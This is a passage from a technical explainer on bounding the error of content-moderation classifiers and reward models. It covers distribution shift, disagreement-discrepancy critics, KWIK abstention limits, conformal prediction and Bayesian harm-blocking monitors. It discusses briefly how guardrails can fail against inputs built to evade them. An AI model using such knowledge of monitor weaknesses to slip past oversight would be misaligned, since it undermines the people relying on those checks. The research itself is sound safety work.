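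Rechecking the labels is usually better. The platform can ask several more moderators about each comment where the first label contradicts the classifier, only about 11 of the 200 undisputed comments. This misses the classifier errors that the first moderator also made, about 5% of them, so an estimate that should be 1.3% would come out at about 1.2%. If the moderators still disagree, the platform should report the comment as contested rather than as an error. Rechecking doesn't help if all the moderators make the same mistake.

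### A bound without new labels

Sometimes nobody can label the new inputs, for example because they are private messages. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, estimate an upper limit on the error from unlabelled inputs. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the deployed classifier h on the original source of data and to contradict it as often as possible on the new inputs. The disagreement discrepancy of a critic c is

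$$\Delta(h,c) = P_{\text{new}}\big(h(x) \ne c(x)\big) - P_{\text{source}}\big(h(x) \ne c(x)\big)$$

If c were the correct rule, the two probabilities would be h's error rates on the new inputs and on the source, so Δ would be exactly the increase in error. We don't know the correct rule, but if some critic has at least as large a discrepancy, then

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \text{error}_{\text{source}}(h) + \Delta(h,c)$$

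In the comment example, suppose the platform has deployed the word rule and the original labels are correct. The attack rule agrees with the word rule on the source and contradicts it on 10% of new comments. The upper limit is therefore 10%, which is also the word rule's true error rate. If the platform had deployed the attack rule instead, the word rule would serve as the critic and the limit would still be 10%, although the attack rule makes no errors.

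With n_S labelled source inputs and n_T unlabelled new ones, the measured limit also needs an allowance for chance. To hold with probability 1 − δ, it must increase by

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

With 1,000 labelled comments, 10,000 unlabelled ones and δ = 0.05, this adds 7.8 percentage points.

The method resembles Rejectron, which also looks for a classifier that contradicts the deployed one only on new inputs. To stop the critic from memorising exceptions, Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to a linear function of the deployed network's features or final outputs. The estimate then depends on the assumption that some critic of this kind would contradict the deployed classifier on new inputs at least as much as the true labels do. This assumption would fail for a classifier whose features did not capture attacks without the insult word, because no critic built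 on those features could find the attack rule.

The bound was tested with δ = 0.01 on 11 image datasets whose new images differed from the training images. The table leaves out networks trained to hide the difference between the two.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error | Cases in which the true error was within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
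| Critic on final outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic on final outputs, no allowance for chance | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Earlier estimate based on the classifier's confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The bound is reliable but loose. Its average gap of 15 points is too large to distinguish a guardrail with a 1% error rate from one with a 10% error rate. The version that uses final outputs also works less well for binary classifiers, because they output little more than one score, and a linear critic can do little with that except move the threshold.

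The bound was much less reliable for the networks that the table omits. For the critic on final outputs, the true error stayed within the bound in only 75% of those cases. These networks are trained to represent old and new images with similar features, which also prevents a critic from treating the images differently.

Training the critic well is a separate difficulty, since a weak critic makes the classifier look safer than it is. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that two earlier training losses, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can favour the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. They propose the loss

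$$-\log\big(1 - p_c(h(x) \mid x)\big)$$

for new inputs, where p_c is the critic's probability for the deployed classifier's answer. It found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of datasets and models. With two classes, all three losses are equivalent, so the change makes no difference to an ordinary safety classifier or to a reward model's choice between two responses. It could matter for a guardrail with a third label such as "Controversial".

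In the same experiments, the true error exceeded the bound more often than it should have when δ was small, with both the new loss and Rosenfeld and Garg's loss. Marchant and colleagues also constructed inputs to make the bound fail, and concluded that its assumption may not hold for such inputs. Since people try to evade guardrails, a platform should treat the bound as a warning sign, not a guarantee.

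### When the estimate expires

An estimate applies to one model, one policy and one source of inputs. If the mix of inputs changes, part of the estimate is easy to update. Suppose the share of disputed comments rises from 2% to 6%. If the error rates within the two groups stay the same, the overall estimate rises from 1.3% to 2.9%, and the platform can calculate this without new labels.

New slang that every model lets through is harder to detect, because it raises the error rate among undisputed comments without changing how many comments are disputed. Moderators can catch it by checking a small random sample of undisputed comments each day. If they check 20 a day and the error rate jumps to 5%, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error within three days.

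A critic can also help detect new kinds of input. Marchant and colleagues trained critics to contradict a classifier on a few recent inputs, then checked whether the critics succeeded more often than they would on inputs from the original source. On heart-disease records with five possible diagnoses, this method needed only 20 unlabelled patients to distinguish a harmful change from no change with an AUROC of 0.98. Text is more varied than these records, so a moderation team would probably need a larger sample.

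When the policy changes, the team can reuse the old test comments, but some need new labels. If the platform decides to allow quoted insults, moderators can relabel the test comments that contain quotations and keep the same weights. The team can also use the old test comments to evaluate a retrained classifier, as long as nobody used them to train it or to choose between versions. If the team adds the 81 errors it found to the training data, it needs new test comments.

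An estimate goes out of date fastest when a language model is being trained against the reward model, because the responses change throughout training. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, lists became far more common than they were in the human data. Reweighting old labels cannot correct for responses that the old sample lacks. If a kind of response makes up one in a million at the start of training and 10% at the end, a sample of 10,000 early responses has a 1% chance of containing one. Developers therefore need to periodically draw new pairs from the current policy, label some of those on which the reward models agree, and stop training if the upper limit on the error rate is too high.

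## What can be guaranteed when the hypothesis space is large

An estimated error rate holds only while new inputs resemble the ones used to estimate it. Some learning theorists have looked for guarantees that hold for any inputs, including ones an adversary picks. The strongest such guarantee is that a classifier never answers wrongly and abstains only a limited number of times. This is possible when the hypothesis space is small, but the number of abstentions soon becomes impractical as the space grows.

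### The KWIK guarantee

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks the correct rule from a known hypothesis space, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or abstains. One wrong answer loses the game, but when the learner abstains, it sees the correct answer. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it makes no mistakes and abstains at most B times, however long the game lasts.

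For a finite set of rules and correct labels, a simple method called enumeration is enough:

1. Start with every rule in the hypothesis space.
2. If all the remaining rules give the same answer to an input, return it.
3. If they differ, abstain, learn the correct answer and remove every rule that got it wrong.

Here is the method on the four comment rules, when the attack rule is correct:

| Comment | Answers of the remaining rules | What the learner does | Rules left |
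|---|---|---|---|
| Word and attack | All flag | Flags | All four |
| Word only | "Word" and "either" flag, the others pass | Abstains, learns "pass" | Attack, both |
| Neither | All pass | Passes | Attack, both |
| Attack only | "Attack" flags, "both" passes | Abstains, learns "flag" | Attack |

The correct rule never gives a wrong answer, so the learner never removes it. When all the remaining rules agree, they agree with the correct rule, so the learner's answer is right. The learner abstains only when two rules differ. At least one of those rules must be wrong, so the learner removes at least one rule each time it abstains. It can remove at most |H| − 1 rules before only the correct one remains, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. For the comment rules the limit is three, and the learner abstained only twice because its first abstention removed two rules.

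Knowing something about the rule can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. In an example from Li and colleagues, a fight breaks out in a bar whenever a certain troublemaker is there without a certain peacemaker. With 20 regulars, there are 1,048,576 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group could abstain once per group. If the learner knows the form of the rule, it has only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker to consider, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times.

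The limit is much higher than for distinguishing queries because the learner can't choose its inputs. Suppose every comment has a severity score from 0 to 999 and the policy forbids every comment at or above an unknown cut-off. A team that could choose which scores to ask about would find the cut-off among 1,000 possibilities with 10 questions, by halving the remaining possibilities each time. But an adversary can present the comments in order from mildest to most severe. Each answer then rules out only one cut-off, and the learner may abstain 999 times.

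### The cost of noisy labels

If moderators sometimes make mistakes, one answer no longer eliminates a rule. The learner's task is then to predict the probability that a moderator would flag a comment, to within ε. Even for a single kind of comment, this takes

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

abstentions, or 185 with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For K hypotheses that each give a probability for every comment, Li and colleagues prove a limit of the order of

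$$\frac{K}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}$$

With K = 1,000 and the same ε and δ, the limit is about 990,000 abstentions (100,000 × 9.9), multiplied by an unspecified constant. Without noise, the limit was 999. Predicting to within 0.05 instead of 0.1 would raise the limit with noise to about 4 million, multiplied by the same constant.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) reaches the same order with Bayes' rule. Its learner starts with equal weights and drops a hypothesis once its weight falls below δ/K. It abstains while any remaining hypothesis is too far from the weighted average. For the four comment rules and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 1.25%. After one correct answer about each kind of disputed comment, only the word rule's weight is below this threshold. The "either" and "both" rules remain until a second pair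 of answers agrees with the first.

This is far from 990,000 because the comment rules make very different predictions and each answer counts against two of them. Lattimore and colleagues note that their limit grows this fast only in the worst case, when a single hypothesis differs from the average at each step.

### How the number of abstentions grows

That worst case arises, for example, when the policy forbids exactly one 20-bit code and the hypothesis space has one rule for each of the 2²⁰ codes. The learner has to abstain on every new code until it sees the forbidden one or only one code is left. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum point out in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that this can take 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions for n bits, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. A learner that passed every code would make one mistake.

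More ordinary rules have the same problem. A conjunction flags a text only if certain features are all present, like the rules "unsafe if A and B are both present" that Oesterling and colleagues fitted to annotators. Li and colleagues show that, with n yes-or-no features, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

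Infinite hypothesis spaces can be easier than these finite ones if their rules have enough structure. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d features and the learner sees the exact score whenever it abstains. If the features (1, 1, 1) score 3 and (1, 0, 0) score 1, then (0, 1, 1) must score 2, whatever the weights are. The learner needs to abstain only when an input is not a linear combination of earlier ones, which can happen at most d times. For a linear head on an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that means at most 4,096 abstentions.

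Noise removes most of this advantage. The known limit for noisy scores is on the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 7 × 10¹⁴ for that head with ε = 0.1. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) cites a much lower limit of d/ε², about 410,000, for inputs that don't depend on the learner's actions. A reward model's inputs don't meet this condition during RLHF, because the policy's responses change with the rewards. People also usually choose between two responses rather than score them.

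A whole neural network far exceeds all of these limits. A classifier with 3 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(48 billion) possible settings. Many of these settings produce the same rule, but nobody knows how to reduce the count to a useful size.

### When the correct rule is missing

All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the correct rule is in the hypothesis space. Without it, a learner can make errors without abstaining. Suppose the attack rule is correct but the space contains only the other three. The first word-only comment divides them, so the learner abstains, and the answer "pass" eliminates the word rule and the "either" rule, leaving only the "both" rule. The learner now wrongly passes every attack-only comment, 40,000 a day on the site with a million comments. It cannot correct this error, because it gets labels only when it abstains, and with one rule left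 it never abstains.

If the answers eliminate every rule, the learner can detect that the correct one was missing, but in the example at least one rule always remains. In the 2016 talk that MIRI published, Taylor made the more general objection that the real world won't be in a system's hypothesis space, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the system.

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the assumption by allowing the best available rule to be slightly wrong. It shows that learning can then become much slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the rules are linear. If it doubled with each dimension, 20 dimensions could require about a million labels, compared with 20 when a linear rule fits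 exactly.

### Allowing a few mistakes

A learner that is allowed to make even one mistake can abstain far less often. Sayedi and colleagues give a method for the case of |H| rules and correct labels. When the remaining rules disagree, the learner abstains if at least √|H| of them are in the minority, and otherwise answers with the majority.

Each abstention removes at least √|H| rules, so there can be at most √|H| abstentions before the first mistake. When the learner does make a mistake, only the minority survives, and that has fewer than √|H| rules. Enumeration then finishes the job with fewer than √|H| further abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|. Repeating the argument for k mistakes gives

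$$(k+1)\,|\mathcal{H}|^{1/(k+1)}$$

For a space of 2²⁰ rules, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner can always follow the majority, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules. For infinite hypothesis spaces, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in terms of the extended Littlestone dimension.

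The general method has to keep track of every rule, which is impossible for large spaces, but some kinds of rule have a shortcut. Suppose a policy forbids any comment containing a phrase from a secret list, drawn from 40 candidate phrases. The learner flags a comment if it contains a phrase already known to be forbidden, and passes it if all its candidate phrases are known to be allowed. Otherwise, if the comment has exactly one undecided phrase, the learner abstains and finds out whether that phrase is forbidden. If it has two or more, the learner flags the comment, and if that is a mistake, all of those phrases must be allowed. The learner never misses a violation, and if it raises M false alarms, it abstains at most 40 − 2M times.

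These results assume that the learner receives the correct answer for every input, including those it answered itself. On a platform, users may appeal when their comments are wrongly removed, but people may never notice an attack that the classifier lets through. The right number of mistakes to allow also depends on how much harm they do. Wrongly removing one joke is acceptable if it avoids a million questions, but missing one threat might not be.

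### Inputs from a fixed source

Other guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. El-Yaniv and Wiener's basic method keeps every rule that fits all m labels and answers only when these rules agree. Balsubramani gives its limit on the probability of abstaining, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(|\mathcal{H}|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

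With 1,000 correct labels and δ = 0.05, the limit on abstentions is 0.6% for four rules and 70% for 1,000 rules. This limit requires a fixed source. In the comment example, the mix of comments is different in deployment, so the method would abstain on 10% of them. It would still make no errors, because the guarantee against errors requires only that the correct rule is among the four.

Even with a fixed source, the method abstains on almost all new points for some simple infinite hypothesis spaces, however many labels it has. In Balsubramani's example, the points lie on two arcs in a plane, with violations on one and acceptable comments on the other, and the rules are straight lines. The lines that fit the labels all agree only inside the two polygons formed by the labelled points on each arc. A new point on an arc almost always falls outside its polygon, so the method abstains on it.

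To see in advance how much abstention to expect, we can use the disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007. Let B(r) be the set of rules that differ from the correct rule h* on at most a share r of inputs. Then

$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{P\big(\text{some rule in } B(r) \text{ contradicts } h^* \text{ on } x\big)}{r}$$

In deployment, the "both" rule differs from the attack rule on 4% of comments and the "either" rule on 6%. Together they contradict it on 10%, so θ = 10/6, or about 1.7. For cut-offs on an evenly distributed score, θ is at most 2. For the 20-bit codes, if all codes are equally common, any two rules differ on only two codes, but some rules disagree on every code, so θ is of the order of a million. Taylor and colleagues note that researchers have used θ to improve limits on the number of labels that active learning needs. A low θ means that getting close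 to the correct rule also removes most of the disagreement. But θ describes only one source of inputs, and if the word and the attack always coincide in that source, θ would not reveal the conflict between them.

Dropping realizability makes the fixed-source guarantee expensive too. Balsubramani describes a version that keeps every rule whose training error is within

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\big(d\ln(2em/d)+\ln(8/\delta)\big)}{m}}$$

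of the best, where d is the VC dimension. Under some conditions, its error on the inputs it answers is no higher than that of the best rule. For the 16 comment rules with 1,000 labels, this tolerance is 104 percentage points, so it would keep every rule, however bad. With a million labels it would be 4.4 points. The statistical tolerance of about 3 points that a team might use with 1,000 labels is more practical, but it doesn't come with this guarantee.

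A platform's traffic is somewhere between a fixed source and an adversary, because most comments come from ordinary users and some from people trying to evade the classifier. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies this mixture. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies the case where the learner doesn't know the ordinary source in advance. Mistakes count on all inputs, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones. The paper proves that over T inputs, for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force a learner to make either on the order of T^α mistakes or on the order of T^(1−α) unnecessary abstentions. With a million comments and α = ½, that is about 1,000 mistakes or 1,000 unnecessary abstentions, ignoring constants. Reviewing 1,000 extra comments would be a tolerable amount of work for people, but 1,000 mistakes would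 be far from a guarantee of never being wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any classifier, however large its hypothesis space, and doesn't assume that the correct rule is in it. In a simple version with a target of 90%, a team:

1. takes labelled comments that it did not use in training and notes the probability that the classifier gave to each comment's actual label;
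2. finds the level that about 90% of these probabilities reach;
3. lists, for a new comment, every label whose probability reaches that level.

If the list has both labels or neither, the classifier abstains. The list contains the correct label about 90% of the time if the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

Exchangeability fails for the inputs that matter most here. Suppose the classifier has learned the word rule and assigns 95% probability to the label it chooses. On the original source, it chooses the moderators' label for 950 of 1,000 comments, so the level is 95%. For a word-only comment, the list contains only "violation", which is wrong. The method would detect no ambiguity in any word-only or attack-only comment.

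Taylor and colleagues consider exchangeability only slightly weaker than the assumption of a fixed source. They also object that a 95% guarantee is too weak where one error could do serious harm. At a million comments a day, it would allow 50,000 lists a day without the correct label.

### A grain of truth

In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor proposed a Bayesian alternative. The system has a prior Q, which gives a probability to every possible rule f. There is also an unknown "true" prior P, and the system should do almost as well as if it had known P. Taylor assumes only that Q contains a grain of truth:

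$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}P(f) \quad \text{for every } f$$

So Q can be wrong in many ways, as long as it never gives a rule less than 1/k of the probability it deserves.

We can work out what this assumption provides if the system sees every label after predicting it. The probability that Q gives to a whole sequence of labels is the sum of Q(f) over all the rules that produce them. It is therefore at least 1/k of the probability that P gives. Taking logarithms,

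$$-\ln Q(\text{labels}) \le -\ln P(\text{labels}) + \ln k$$

The left-hand side is the system's total loss, so using the wrong prior adds at most ln k to it, however many inputs there are. With k = 1,000, the extra loss is at most about 6.9.

The same logarithm keeps the total loss small even when the hypothesis space is huge. An even prior over the 2²⁰ codes gives the correct one a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the total loss is at most 13.9, compared with a million abstentions under KWIK. However, a low total loss can still include a catastrophic mistake. A system that was 99.9% sure a comment was harmless would lose only 6.9 if the comment turned out to be a credible threat. Taylor described the work as unfinished, but said initial results suggested that a system could do well while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases.

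Taylor and colleagues add that a system of this kind could represent ambiguity using a single joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions, with at least one good component, rather than as disagreement between particular rules. Computing exactly with such a distribution would be intractable, so the system would need approximations.

### Planning for the most cautious plausible hypothesis

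Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a Bayesian approach to decide when to block an AI system's action. They assume that one of several theories consistent with the data is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote among the theories could reject the correct one, but the highest estimate of harm from any of them is at least as high as the correct estimate.

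Since some theories are more plausible than others, they choose the theory that maximises

$$P(\tau \mid D) \times P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

where τ is a theory, D the data and x the proposed action. They then use that theory's estimate of harm as the limit. Suppose one theory has a 90% posterior probability and puts the risk at 1%, while another has 10% and puts it at 50%. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the limit is 50%. Averaging the two estimates would give only 5.9%.

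Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent data from a fixed source, this limit is always at least as high as the true risk after enough observations. The proof assumes that the set of theories is countable and includes the true theory, and that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability. It doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

It also requires every theory to predict a different distribution of observations, but when data are ambiguous, some theories predict the same one. Suppose the word rule starts with a weight of 99% and the attack rule with 1%. Data from the original source fit both equally well, so the weights never change. For an attack-only comment, multiplying each rule's weight by its predicted risk gives 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for the word rule and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for the attack rule. The method chooses the word rule and puts the risk at 5%, when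 the true risk is 95%. With equal weights, it would choose the attack rule and block the comment. Its caution therefore depends on the prior giving the correct rule a substantial weight.

### Choosing among rules that fit

No algorithm can avoid the need for such a preference. Balsubramani reports a proof that any method certain to avoid errors must abstain on every input where two rules that fit all the labels disagree. Any answer would contradict one of the two rules, and that rule could be the correct one. A large network can memorise either answer to almost any new comment, so a method that treats every rule the network can represent as possibly correct has to abstain on almost everything.

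Practical detectors avoid this problem by excluding most rules. Retraining with new seeds finds only the rules that training tends to reach. Methods that train models to disagree find the conflicting rules that a network learns most easily. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic is limited to linear functions of existing features. Refitting a classifier with one answer reversed requires a limit on how far the weights can move. Each detector favours rules that are simple in some sense, though that sense differs between methods.

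There is a good case for relying on a preference for simpler rules, because ordinary prediction already relies on it. A classifier judges a new comment correctly only because training did not produce a rule with an exception for that comment. Anyone who rejects the preference when looking for ambiguity therefore has no reason to trust the classifier's other answers. The preference also seems to be strong in practice. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained from different pretraining seeds ranked about 80% of response pairs the same way, although networks of that size could have fitted the training data and disagreed far more. Favouring simpler rules also avoids asking moderators about arbitrary exceptions, such as whether a comment should be judged differently on public holidays.

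A Bayesian predictor's expected total error can be bounded even when the hypothesis space is infinite. Lattimore and colleagues cite Ray Solomonoff's result that this error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If we give a rule that takes b bits to describe a prior weight of about 2⁻ᵇ, the bound is about 69 when the true rule takes 100 bits to describe.

However, the intended rule may not be the simplest one that fits. Taylor and colleagues expect a classifier to find very simple boundaries, such as brightness in the tank story. They also report that Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, recalled a classifier in his laboratory that learned to tell types of bug apart on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which changed from day to day. In Pagliardini and colleagues' experiment, classifiers learned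 the colours of digits instead of their shapes. The insult word is likewise much simpler to detect than an attack, and a policy with exceptions for quotation and news reports is even more complicated.

Which rules count as simple also depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues found that, of two networks, the one that did better on one set of unlabelled images did worse on another. We also can't use the labels to check whether a network's preference among rules is right, because that preference only matters when the rules fit the labels equally well.

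A strong preference for simple rules harms the search for ambiguity more than it harms learning. Suppose the word rule takes 10 bits to describe and the attack rule takes 40. The prior odds are then 2³⁰ to one, about a billion to one, in favour of the word rule. If moderators mislabel 5% of comments, each correct label on a word-only comment multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of the attack rule, so eight such labels in a row would overturn the prior. But the expected information from the first label is less than four billionths of a bit, so a team that chose questions by expected information would never ask for that label.

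It therefore makes sense to prefer simple rules less strongly when looking for ambiguous inputs than when answering the rest. A team could deploy the simplest rule that fits but compare it with much more complicated ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of rules and, in the worst case, the number of abstentions. There are about a trillion 40-bit rules, too many to check, so the team has to decide which complicated rules to include. The moderators who know what the policy is for are probably the best people to ask.
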